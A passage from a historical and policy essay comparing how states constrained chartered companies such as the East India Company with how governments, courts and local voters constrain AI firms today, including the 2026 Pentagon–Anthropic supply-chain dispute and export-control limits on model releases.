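A century later, two Armenian merchants did better by suing an official who had retired to England. As governor of Bengal, Harry Verelst had wanted them out of the region, and in 1768 the nawab of neighbouring Awadh arrested them at his request. Verelst argued that the nawab was a sovereign prince and had made the arrest himself. An Indian ruler could provide useful cover for English power in Bengal, but the English court considered who was behind the arrest and held Verelst liable, because the nawab had acted out of fear of the company.

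The courts also held the company to its ordinary business contracts. In 1785 a man asked the Court of Chancery to make the company disclose evidence, saying that it had broken a lease for the supply of tobacco in Madras. The company claimed to have acted as a sovereign. The judge, Sir Lloyd Kenyon, replied that it had also made a private contract and was liable on it like anybody else.

### Act of state

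The courts treated treaties and conquests differently. In the Nabob of Arcot's suit against the company, known to lawyers as the case of the Nabob of the Carnatic, Lord Chancellor Thurlow held in 1791 that the company's charters did not by themselves excuse it from answering the suit. The company won in 1793 without having to prove that it was sovereign everywhere, because it could be a subject in England and still have dealt with the nabob as one independent state deals with another.

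Later judges developed this reasoning into the act of state doctrine. In the form that protected companies, the doctrine prevents an English court from judging the British state's sovereign acts against foreigners abroad. It also covers acts that the state approves only afterwards. In 1848 a Spanish slave trader lost a suit against a British naval officer who had freed his slaves and burned his property in West Africa, because the government had since approved the officer's actions.

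The leading company case came from Tanjore, in southern India. Its raja died in 1855 without a son, and the company declared that his state had ended. Officials then arrived with troops and took everything in the palace, including his private property. His senior widow, Kamachee Boye, sued for the private property and won in the Supreme Court at Madras. By the time the appeal reached the Privy Council in London, the Crown had taken over the government of India, so the defendant was a British minister.

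In 1859 the Privy Council reversed the decision. Lord Kingsdown concluded that the officials had seized the property by sovereign power, rather than under some claim of legal right, which a court could have examined. He did not say that the seizure was just. In dealings between states, he wrote, ordinary courts have "neither the means of deciding what is right nor the power of enforcing" a decision.

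Perversely, this rule protected the officials because they claimed no legal right to the jewels, which left the court nothing to examine. If they had claimed the jewels as payment of a debt, the widow could have asked a court whether the debt existed. Instead, her only hope was the government's goodwill, and in 1862 the government returned the private property.

In 1793 the Chancery judges had compared the company to an independent state, but Kingsdown treated it as acting on behalf of the Crown. On his view, the company's protection came from Britain, so a company that broke with its home state would have no claim to it.

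The protection that covered the taking of Tanjore did not cover everything a ruler did. In 1861 a court in Calcutta held the government liable for an accident at its dockyard, where workmen had dropped a piece of iron and frightened a steamship company's horse. The court reasoned that a dockyard was a business that a private person could have run, and that the East India Company would also have been liable for the accident.

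### Who owned Rhodesia

The British South Africa Company governed Southern Rhodesia from the 1890s and sold land there as though it were the owner. The white settlers objected to the company keeping the proceeds. In 1914 the British government asked the Privy Council who owned the unsold land. The decision, *In re Southern Rhodesia*, appeared in the law reports of 1919.

The company relied partly on a concession that King Lobengula granted in 1891 to Eduard Lippert, a German financier, who sold it to the company. The concession gave its holder the power to grant land in Lobengula's territory for a hundred years. Lord Sumner, who gave the judgment, held that at most this let the holder grant land on Lobengula's behalf. He held that it did not make the company the owner, and that it ended when the company overthrew Lobengula.

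The company also argued that it had conquered the country with its own men and money and had run it ever since. Sumner replied, much as Pratt and Yorke had advised in 1757, that what British subjects conquer belongs to the Crown. The company had governed as the Crown's agent, and an agent does not come to own an estate by managing it for a long time. Sumner also rejected the African inhabitants' claim, partly because he thought some peoples' ideas of property were too unlike European ones for a court to recognise, and concluded that the Crown owned the land.

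But the Privy Council also held that the company, as an agent that had governed at a loss, could recover the shortfall from the Crown when its administration ended. In 1923 the British government paid it £3.75 million and took over. The company kept its mineral rights, and in 1924 it paid its shareholders their first dividend. It probably would have had no claim to the government's money if it had ruled in its own name.

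The courts were useful to companies as well as dangerous. They could award damages to plaintiffs such as Skinner and deny a company ownership of the land it governed, but they also enforced its contracts, upheld its monopoly against Sandys and dismissed claims by rulers it had dispossessed. A company outside the reach of English courts would have escaped the lawsuits but lost this protection. The act of state defence mattered more to a company that sold its goods in London than it would have to one with no assets in England, because the London seller always had property there that a creditor or victim could seize.

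### Venezuela's gold

A dispute over gold at the Bank of England shows that even a government with an army can lose access to its property when another state withholds recognition. Venezuela's central bank keeps about 31 tonnes there. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the presidential election of May 2018, which Britain considered deeply flawed. In February 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. Each man appointed a board to run the central bank, and the boards sent conflicting instructions about its assets in London. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for not following its instructions, and the Bank asked the court which board to obey.

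*“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (UK Supreme Court, 2021) involved gold then worth about $1.95 billion. Maduro's board argued that he exercised all the powers of government in Venezuela. Guaidó's side conceded that Maduro's government had at least some effective control, and the lower courts made no finding about how much. Britain's conduct was mixed. It kept its ambassador in Caracas, left Venezuela's ambassador in place in London and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative.

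The UK Supreme Court held that recognition is a matter for the government and that judges must treat its statement on whom it recognises as conclusive, a rule called the "one voice" principle. The British government had recognised Guaidó as president of Venezuela, so English courts could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose.

The judges then applied a second form of the act of state doctrine, under which English courts do not question what a foreign government does within its own territory. Since Guaidó was the recognised president, this doctrine protected his appointments to the board. Venezuela's highest court had declared them void, but English courts could not give effect to a ruling that depended on Guaidó not being president. The judges sent the remaining questions back to a lower court, which decided for Guaidó's board in 2022. The Court of Appeal agreed the next year, as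 Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains. By then the opposition had abolished Guaidó's interim presidency, and the gold stayed where it was.

The ruling had less effect on who governed Venezuela. Maduro stayed in power without the gold until American forces captured him on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then took over as interim president. Two days after the capture, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that the Bank would make its own decision, but that Britain wanted to keep up the pressure for a transition to democracy. WWBL reported that she thought the gold was unlikely to be released while Britain did not recognise the administration in Caracas.

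The two Venezuelan sides have since stopped competing for the gold. In August they agreed to seek it together to pay for rebuilding after the June 2026 earthquakes, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). In October Rodríguez demanded an end to "the theft of our gold", as Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026) reported. In November the ruling party said that three government and three opposition representatives would travel to London to continue the negotiations, according to La Verdad's *Alto funcionario británico vendrá al país en los “próximos días”* (2026).

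A British minister, Chris Elmore, discussed the gold with Venezuela's foreign minister in Caracas on 7 December 2026. The British embassy said that its government was not a party to the court case. According to La Verdad's *Gobierno interino aborda con el Reino Unido trámites para el desbloqueo* (2026), the embassy also repeated the Bank of England's position that it cannot act until a British court makes a new order stating who has legal authority over the gold. The parties will have to go back to court to get one.

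## Whether these limits bound companies as tightly as labour did

The reply to the automation argument depends on its second premise, that the need for permission restrained companies about as tightly as their dependence on soldiers and officials did. Three questions help compare these restraints in each case where someone withheld permission or labour from a company. Did the company lose its territory or have to govern differently? How quickly did this happen? Could the company get the same permission or labour from somebody else?

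### Soldiers who could leave

The East India Company's army was overwhelmingly Indian. The company had about 9,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers) in 1765, 155,000 in 1808 and 200,000 in 1856. The Victorian Web lists 235,684 Indian troops and 13,715 Europeans in the company's forces in 1845. About 28,000 more British soldiers in India belonged to royal regiments, which the British government supplied.

Sepoys sometimes left the company's service. Welsch (2022), in *The Company That Lived-and Died-by the Sword*, describes Madar Khan, an Indian officer who decided in 1797 that his European commander had unjustly imprisoned a Muslim holy man. Khan thought this released him from his obligations, so he took several dozen sepoys to the neighbouring state of Hyderabad, where he found a better-paid post. The company pressured Hyderabad into handing him over and then executed him.

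Over time the company's soldiers had fewer chances to serve elsewhere, because the company made allied rulers keep smaller armies. The company also gave its soldiers reasons to stay by paying them on time, providing pensions, and giving sepoys on leave the right to have their lawsuits heard before other people's. Its dependence on soldiers therefore cost it money every month, whether or not anyone mutinied.

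### Two revolts by officers

In January 1766 Clive obeyed the directors' orders and cut double batta, a field allowance that the nawab had started paying after Plassey. Malcolm describes in *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* how nearly 200 officers in Bengal agreed to resign together. Each signed a £500 bond not to take his commission back until the company restored the allowance. The timing favoured the officers, because more than 50,000 Maratha troops were advancing towards the frontier.

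Clive refused to give in. He sent to Madras for replacements and asked the private merchants of Calcutta to serve as officers, though only two agreed. When European soldiers at Monghyr took up arms to follow their officers out, a sepoy battalion stopped them. Another battalion marched 104 miles in 54 hours to Allahabad, where the commander used it to make his officers submit. Clive ordered double pay for the Indian troops for two months. The resignations had begun on 1 May, and the protest collapsed before the end of the month. The officers who got their commissions back had to sign on for three years and promise a year's notice before leaving.

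Malcolm, a general who admired Clive, credits the outcome to Clive's firmness. But he records that Clive allowed the frontier commander, in "the utmost extremity", to make terms with the officers. If the Marathas had attacked in May, the officers might well have won.

The Madras officers went further in 1809. Many were in debt, and the company had recently abolished their share of sales in the military bazaars and a profitable contract for supplying tents and transport. According to Business Standard's *The little-known mutiny by British officers in Madras*, an extract from a book on the period, only 150 of 1,300 officers signed the declaration of loyalty that the governor, Sir George Barlow, demanded. The rest locked up their colonels and broke into treasuries to pay their sepoys. Southern India was in disorder from early July to mid-September.

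Barlow had royal regiments to use against the mutinous officers. Near Seringapatam, royal dragoons attacked a column of sepoys who were following their officers' orders. The official count was nine dead and 281 missing, but the true number of dead may have been about 300. Deccan Herald's *The bloody great white mutiny* reports that courts martial dismissed the mutineers, but this cannot be true of most of them, since it would have left the company with hardly any officers in Madras. The governor-general pardoned nearly all of them.

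The officers failed both times because the company could use one group of soldiers against another. In 1766 sepoys kept order while their European officers refused to serve. In 1809 the company relied on the king's troops, which it could not have counted on during a quarrel with the king's government. Permission from the home state was thus also a source of labour, so the two limits are harder to compare than the second premise assumes.

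### 1857 and 1858

In 1857 so many of the company's soldiers mutinied at once that by the end of June it had lost control of much of the Ganges valley between Delhi and Allahabad. On 10 May sepoys at Meerut rose against their officers and set off for Delhi. The National Army Museum puts the Bengal Army that year at 135,000 Indians and 24,000 Europeans, and most of the Indians mutinied.

The usual explanation for the 1857 revolt is that the army had introduced cartridges which sepoys believed to contain cow and pig fat, offensive to Hindus and Muslims respectively. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the essential cause was the sepoys' grievances about their service, which they often covered with complaints about caste. S. N. Sen, who wrote the Indian government's official history in 1957, thought the revolt began as a fight for religion. David's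 account makes it a labour dispute with armed employees, while Sen's suggests that the company had lost its legitimacy among them. On both accounts, the company lost the acceptance of soldiers it relied on to stay in power.

The rebels also wanted a title, so at Delhi they proclaimed the old Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their ruler. The company had taken his grandfather's name off its coins twenty-two years earlier.

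The company's other armies mostly stayed loyal. Rikhye's *India* (2002), a list of the regiments that rebelled, counts only two battalions from outside the Bengal Army that seem to have joined. It also reports that British troop numbers rose from about 24,000 to about 80,000. With these men and new recruits from the Punjab, the British retook Delhi in September 1857 and Lucknow the following March.

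Parliament passed the Act that ended company rule in August 1858, when the worst of the fighting was over. Phillips and Sharman call the rebellion the "deathblow" to the company, and it does explain why Parliament acted when it did. Welsch adds that the company's officers had long justified their power by claiming that only they could keep the sepoys obedient, and in 1857 they visibly failed to do so. But the rebellion alone did not settle who would govern India afterwards. Ministers could have returned the recovered territory to the company and told it to reform its army, but they chose not to, and the company had no way to force them.

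The directors objected in a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the company in London. They argued that the company had acquired India for Britain at its own expense. But by then they could hardly have done more than petition, because most of the Bengal Army was gone and the queen had tens of thousands of soldiers in India. Their obedience in 1858 is therefore weaker evidence that the charter constrained them than their concessions in 1833 and 1853, when they still had a large army that obeyed them.

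Even Parliament could not transfer soldiers as easily as territory. Brereton's *The White Mutiny* describes how the government tried to move the company's European troops into the royal army, and many objected that they had enlisted with the company and nobody could hand them over without asking. *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny* reports that the government avoided a possible mutiny by granting them some of the privileges they had under the company, and thousands of others took a discharge. By contrast, the government kept only about 8,000 of the Bengal Army's 120,000 sepoys and removed many who had stayed loyal.

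### Governing without permission

In ordinary years nobody in London could exercise this kind of control, because an exchange of letters with India took ten months. In 1774 Hastings hired out company troops to the ruler of Awadh for 4 million rupees to conquer the neighbouring Rohillas, although the directors opposed such wars. The Rohillas had already lost by the time the news reached London and the directors censured him.

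In March 1783, after learning that the directors had voted to dismiss him, Hastings wrote to them that his authority had for a while been "wholly destroyed," but that another had replaced it, "armed with the public belief of an influence invisibly upholding it." *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* infers that he meant authority won through war and diplomacy. The wording also suggests that people in India may have gone on obeying Hastings because they assumed that someone powerful still supported him. If so, he depended on people believing he had permission, and they kept believing it after he had lost it.

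The directors had also told Hastings not to interfere in disputes between "country powers", meaning Indian states. In 1784 he interfered at Delhi anyway. He argued that a country power had to be permanent and that the emperor's was not, and his remark that the emperor's authority was a splendid bubble was part of this excuse. When he came home the next year, the directors thanked him unanimously. That July his former council publicly warned Indian rulers not to interpret Parliament's new Act, which forbade schemes of conquest, in any way that weakened the company's "actual authority".

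Despite the ban on conquest, the company conquered most of the rest of India over the next sixty-five years. The clearest case is Sind, on the lower Indus, which Sir Charles Napier conquered in 1843. The directors thought the war unjust, and the next year they recalled Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general who had supported Napier. But Britain kept Sind and did not restore its rulers.

James Brooke governed Sarawak, on the north-west coast of Borneo, for two decades before Britain accepted it as a separate state. Britain did so in the early 1860s, when it agreed to appoint a consul. Brooke was an English adventurer with an inheritance and an armed schooner, but he had no charter. He took over the government in 1841 after helping the sultan of Brunei's representative put down a rebellion in Sarawak, and he went on to make laws, collect taxes and fight wars.

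Brooke had some outside authorisation, since he held Sarawak by a grant from the sultan. The Royal Navy attacked his enemies, whom he described as pirates. Britain also knighted him and made him governor of Labuan, a nearby island, but avoided defining his status in Sarawak. He lacked formal recognition and ruled without it. He came closest to losing Sarawak in February 1857, when Chinese gold miners rebelled and burned down his house, and local fighters under his nephew helped him regain control. Still, he evidently doubted that Sarawak would last without a state's backing, because he spent years asking Britain for recognition or protection and, when it refused, considered offering Sarawak to other countries.

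### Does recognition merely follow power?

Sarawak and Sind suggest that recognition follows power. On this view, governments accept whoever controls a place because dealing with the real ruler is convenient and removing him is expensive. This would mean that the Ostend merchants and the Scots at Darien failed and went unrecognised because they were weak, and that recognition had no separate effect. A company with enough force could then expect recognition eventually.

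This can't be the whole story, because companies that were profitable and firmly in control also lost their powers. The Ostend Company was making excellent profits when the emperor suspended it. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, had its own courts and the right to raise armies, and it claimed an enormous part of what is now Canada. It made its money from the fur trade and was still solvent two centuries later, when Britain wanted the territory for the new Canadian state. The company surrendered the territory in 1869–70 for £300,000 and some of the land, then continued as an ordinary business until 2025. Even the East India Company, which had a large army when these two did not, gave way to Parliament.

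The home state was stronger than the company in each case, but a reply that appeals to this strength changes the objection, because the outcome then depended on the state's reach over the company's owners and goods rather than on the company's control of its territory. There is no good historical case of a company with a strong army whose owners all lived beyond any hostile state's reach, so the record cannot show whether such a company would have needed anybody's recognition.

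Even when other states accepted a company's conquests, they tended to treat them as belonging to its home state. Max Huber did the same in the Palmas award. *Imperium in Imperio*, den Blanken's thesis on the Dutch West India Company, cites a study by J. A. Somers that also rejects the idea that the Dutch East India Company was legally sovereign. Den Blanken finds, however, that practice was less clear-cut. In the 1660s Dutch lawyers argued over whether Isaac Coymans, who had helped finance a rival company under the Danish flag, could be guilty of treason against a private trading company. Recognition often followed power, but the company that had exercised the power did not necessarily receive the title.

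### The cases side by side

| What the company lost | Did its rule end or change? | How fast? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal officers, 1766 | No; contracts became stricter | Weeks | Sepoys; officers from Madras |
| Madras officers, 1809 | Control lapsed, then returned | Days; over in about ten weeks | Royal regiments |
| Bengal sepoys, 1857 | Control of much of north India collapsed | Weeks | British and Punjabi troops |
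| Mughal goodwill, 1686–90 | Lost its posts in Bengal until it submitted | Up to four years | None |
| English trading rights, 1698 | Merged with its rival | Eleven years | Shares in the rival |
| Dutch and British acceptance, Ostend | Trade closed | Nine years from the charter | A Swedish flag, for the investors |
| English supplies, Darien, 1699 | Colony abandoned, mainly because of disease | Months | None nearby |
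| Credit in London, 1772 | New supervision by Parliament | Under a year | A government loan |
| Brazilian acceptance, Acre | Rule never began | Under two years | None |
| British recognition, Sarawak | No | No effect for twenty years | Brunei's grant; naval help |
| British support, Hudson's Bay Company | Government ended, trade continued | About two years | None |
| Parliament's consent, India, 1858 | Rule ended | Under a year | None |

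When soldiers or officers withdrew their labour, the company felt it within days or weeks. It usually found replacements, and no revolt by itself ended the company's rule for good. States took longer to withdraw permission, and the company often had years to bargain or pay. But it could rarely replace the permission of its home state, because no other government could make its sales in London legal. In the Mughal case, however, Aurangzeb's displeasure hurt the company as quickly as a mutiny might have, because he too had soldiers on the spot.

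These cases are not a fair sample. Historians know a great deal about chartered companies because their boards kept minutes and got into lawsuits. Groups that seized territory without a charter left far fewer records, and a few may have governed quite successfully for a time. If so, permission mattered less than the surviving cases suggest. But merchants who gave up because they could not get a charter are just as hard to find, and they would be evidence that permission mattered more. The record of mutinies is also selective, because it leaves out the concessions that prevented revolts. The company kept most of its soldiers most of the time by paying them and respecting their customs.

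On balance, the second premise is false as it stands. Labour limited the company daily, because it had to keep its soldiers willing to serve, and this affected how it spent its revenue and what it dared to ask of them. Outside authorisation limited it only at intervals. From 1773 Parliament revisited the charter roughly every twenty years, and in between it usually heard about a war after the fighting had started.

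The home state could end company rule, and the company could not easily replace the home state. This weaker premise still counts against the idea that a company without workers would be free of states, but it offers much less protection to the people such a company governs. The directors' censure of Hastings did nothing for the Rohillas, and Parliament's power to close the company did not prevent the annexation of Sind.

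Some of this looseness came from distance. By the 1870s a telegram could travel between London and Calcutta in hours, and ministers could learn of a war while there was still time to stop it. The East India Company had stopped governing more than a decade earlier, so we can't know how it would have behaved under a Parliament that could respond the same day.

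## What AI firms need from states today

No AI company governs territory, so none needs a charter like the one Rhodes sought in 1889. The large ones still need states to let them own property, release their products, obtain chips and build data centres. Governments can act on them far faster than Parliament could act on a governor in Calcutta. In 2026 the US Pentagon stopped buying Anthropic's Claude models and barred defence contractors from using them on military work, and the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days.

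### What firms get by permission

Incorporation is the easiest to get, since anyone can register a company. The attorney general of Delaware, where most large American firms are registered, can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses it, but this almost never happens. A firm can also move its registration to another state, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 was harder because a charity controlled the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop it, and OpenAI accepted conditions from both before going ahead.

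An AI firm's most valuable property is often its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI system. The firm protects them mainly through trade-secret law. No major legal system lets an AI own property, so even a firm run entirely by machines would need a registered company to hold its assets.

Chips are much harder to replace than a certificate of incorporation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that AI firms use, with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States each control exports at some point in this supply chain, and any of them could interrupt it. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but American firms still depend on a foreign manufacturer.

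| What a firm gets | Who can withhold it | Other ways to get it | What automation could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation and property rights | The state of registration; courts | Registration elsewhere | Paperwork |
| Permission to release and export models | National governments | None in the home market | Compliance work |
| Chips | Manufacturers; the Taiwanese, Dutch and US governments | Stockpiles; older chips | Some design and factory work |
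| Sites and power | Local voters, councils, utilities, regulators | Another town or country; private generators, with permits | Builders and operating staff |
| Customers | The customers; governments that ban purchases | Other customers | Sales staff |
| Capital | Investors, lenders, securities regulators | Profits, if there are any | Some of the wage bill |
| Courts | Judges; legislatures that set their powers | Arbitration, though courts enforce the awards | Lawyers' work |

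Automation would replace work in every row but not the decisions, and it could increase some of these needs. A firm that replaced its engineers with AI would pay less in wages and more for computing, which takes chips, land and a lot of electricity. It would depend less on its staff and more on the governments and voters who control those supplies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Phillips recounts in *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model the military could use for classified work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator.

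The Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had asked how the Pentagon was using its model. Officials worried that the company might object to some uses and try to limit them.

That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which he formally did on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),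 which takes its chronology from a later court opinion, adds that the department set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to guard against sabotage. They cover the risk that someone may tamper with a product, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function," to spy on or disrupt the systems that use it. Phillips notes that the government had previously applied one of these laws only to foreign companies with alleged ties to hostile governments.

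The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, a federal district court in California and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views, had given it no chance to respond and had no evidence of sabotage. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider government ban. Semafor pointed out that the Pentagon could still hire other companies.

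On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The California injunction dealt with a different designation, and the wider ban stayed blocked, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Congressional Research Service nonetheless wrote that the appeals court's order undid the injunction.

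Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The military blogger CDR Salamander reproduces these passages of the ruling in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she also noted that officials kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

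Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He said in September that the Washington court had never suspended the second designation, and that he considered that case more important. He also said the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

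On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the department had grounds to doubt that Claude would work as the department intended. Restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, he wrote, and the company and the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he found that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its support for regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding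 within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

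### Who may limit military use

The Pentagon argued that the government, not technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). There is a good democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the department feared that Anthropic would alter the software if it disliked an operation.

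Anthropic claimed only a right to decide what it would sell. Amodei granted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's models were not reliable enough to power them. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, as it eventually did. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had also told other companies not to use Claude.

"Any lawful use" also restrains the military less than it may appear. Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models. Apart from the law of war, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote for itself. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. A secretary who wanted to use such weapons more freely could rewrite much of the directive and would only have to notify Congress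 within thirty days.

Some people wanted Congress to decide, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. A letter to congressional committees, described in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), argued that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, because "That is Congress's job." According to MeriTalk, Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would ban the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches or conduct mass surveillance. It would also require explicit human authorisation for lethal drone strikes. A statute like this would answer the Pentagon's democratic objection and apply equally to every supplier's model.

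OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the break with Anthropic. It announced that it had secured limits on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, asks how OpenAI would enforce these limits and finds that its stated remedy was to end the contract. That threat constrains the Pentagon only to the extent that it needs OpenAI's product.

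The designation did not make Anthropic change its terms, and the company grew quickly while it was in force. Its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to Legis1. Anthropic had told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some defence contractors did stop using Claude, while others waited to see what happened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

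Judge Lin's orders blocked the wider government ban for most of this time. Anthropic got through the dispute partly because it had many other customers and partly because it could ask one branch of its home state for protection from another.

### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not have created one, because the courts would immediately block a permit system without a basis in statute.

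The Commerce Department already had such a basis in the export-control laws. On 12 June it prohibited foreigners from using Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, and Mythos 5, the more powerful model behind it. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans as well, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

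OpenAI soon faced a milder version of the same pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default." OpenAI was responding to a request, not an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

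The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the Trump administration's new arrangement for releasing AI models as involuntary licensing. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached much the same view. The administration reportedly finished the details of its framework in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a company has to do to get its model released.

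Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months but complied with the Commerce Department almost immediately. It could still sell Claude to banks and software firms when the military would not buy it, but the export order affected every customer for its best models at once. The order was also harder to challenge in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual review of agency actions. No other government could have given Anthropic permission to sell these models in the United States, just as no foreign ruler could have let the East India Company sell tea in London.

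But nineteen days is a short time. The episode is good evidence that the US government can interrupt an AI firm's business almost overnight, and weaker evidence that it could keep the best American models off the market for a year, since customers would complain and foreign competitors would gain.

### Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They voted against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

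These votes took place where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure on the ballot, so other towns may be more welcoming. A developer that loses in one county can also apply in the next. Local refusals would seriously limit an AI firm only if they became common enough to leave few good sites, or if state legislatures copied them. Until then they mainly cause delays, though delays matter a lot to firms racing each other to build.

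Automation does not let a developer avoid local votes on data centres, and it may make them harder to win. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so a town gives up few permanent jobs by refusing one. If robots did the building, the developer would also have fewer construction jobs to offer.

### What lost customers would cost

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of what would happen if a government cut the company off from many of its customers. Fortune's November 2026 report, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts revenue at $17 billion and the operating loss at $567 million, which implies operating costs of about $17.6 billion. The table shows the quarterly gap between costs and revenue if a quarter or half of the revenue disappeared. In one column all costs stay the same, and in the other only half do, while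 the rest fall in proportion to revenue.

| Revenue cut off | Revenue left | Gap if costs stay the same | Gap if half of costs fall with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| A quarter | $12.75 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Half | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

If costs stayed the same for a year, losing a quarter of revenue would leave a gap of about $19 billion, and losing half would leave a gap of about $36 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or twenty-six years at half that rate.

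These sums are rough. The $17 billion is rounded, and operating costs usually include items such as depreciation that do not use cash in the same quarter. Adding the commitments to the gap would be wrong, because they fall due later and some will then become operating costs. The example also leaves out the cash Anthropic already has and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares).

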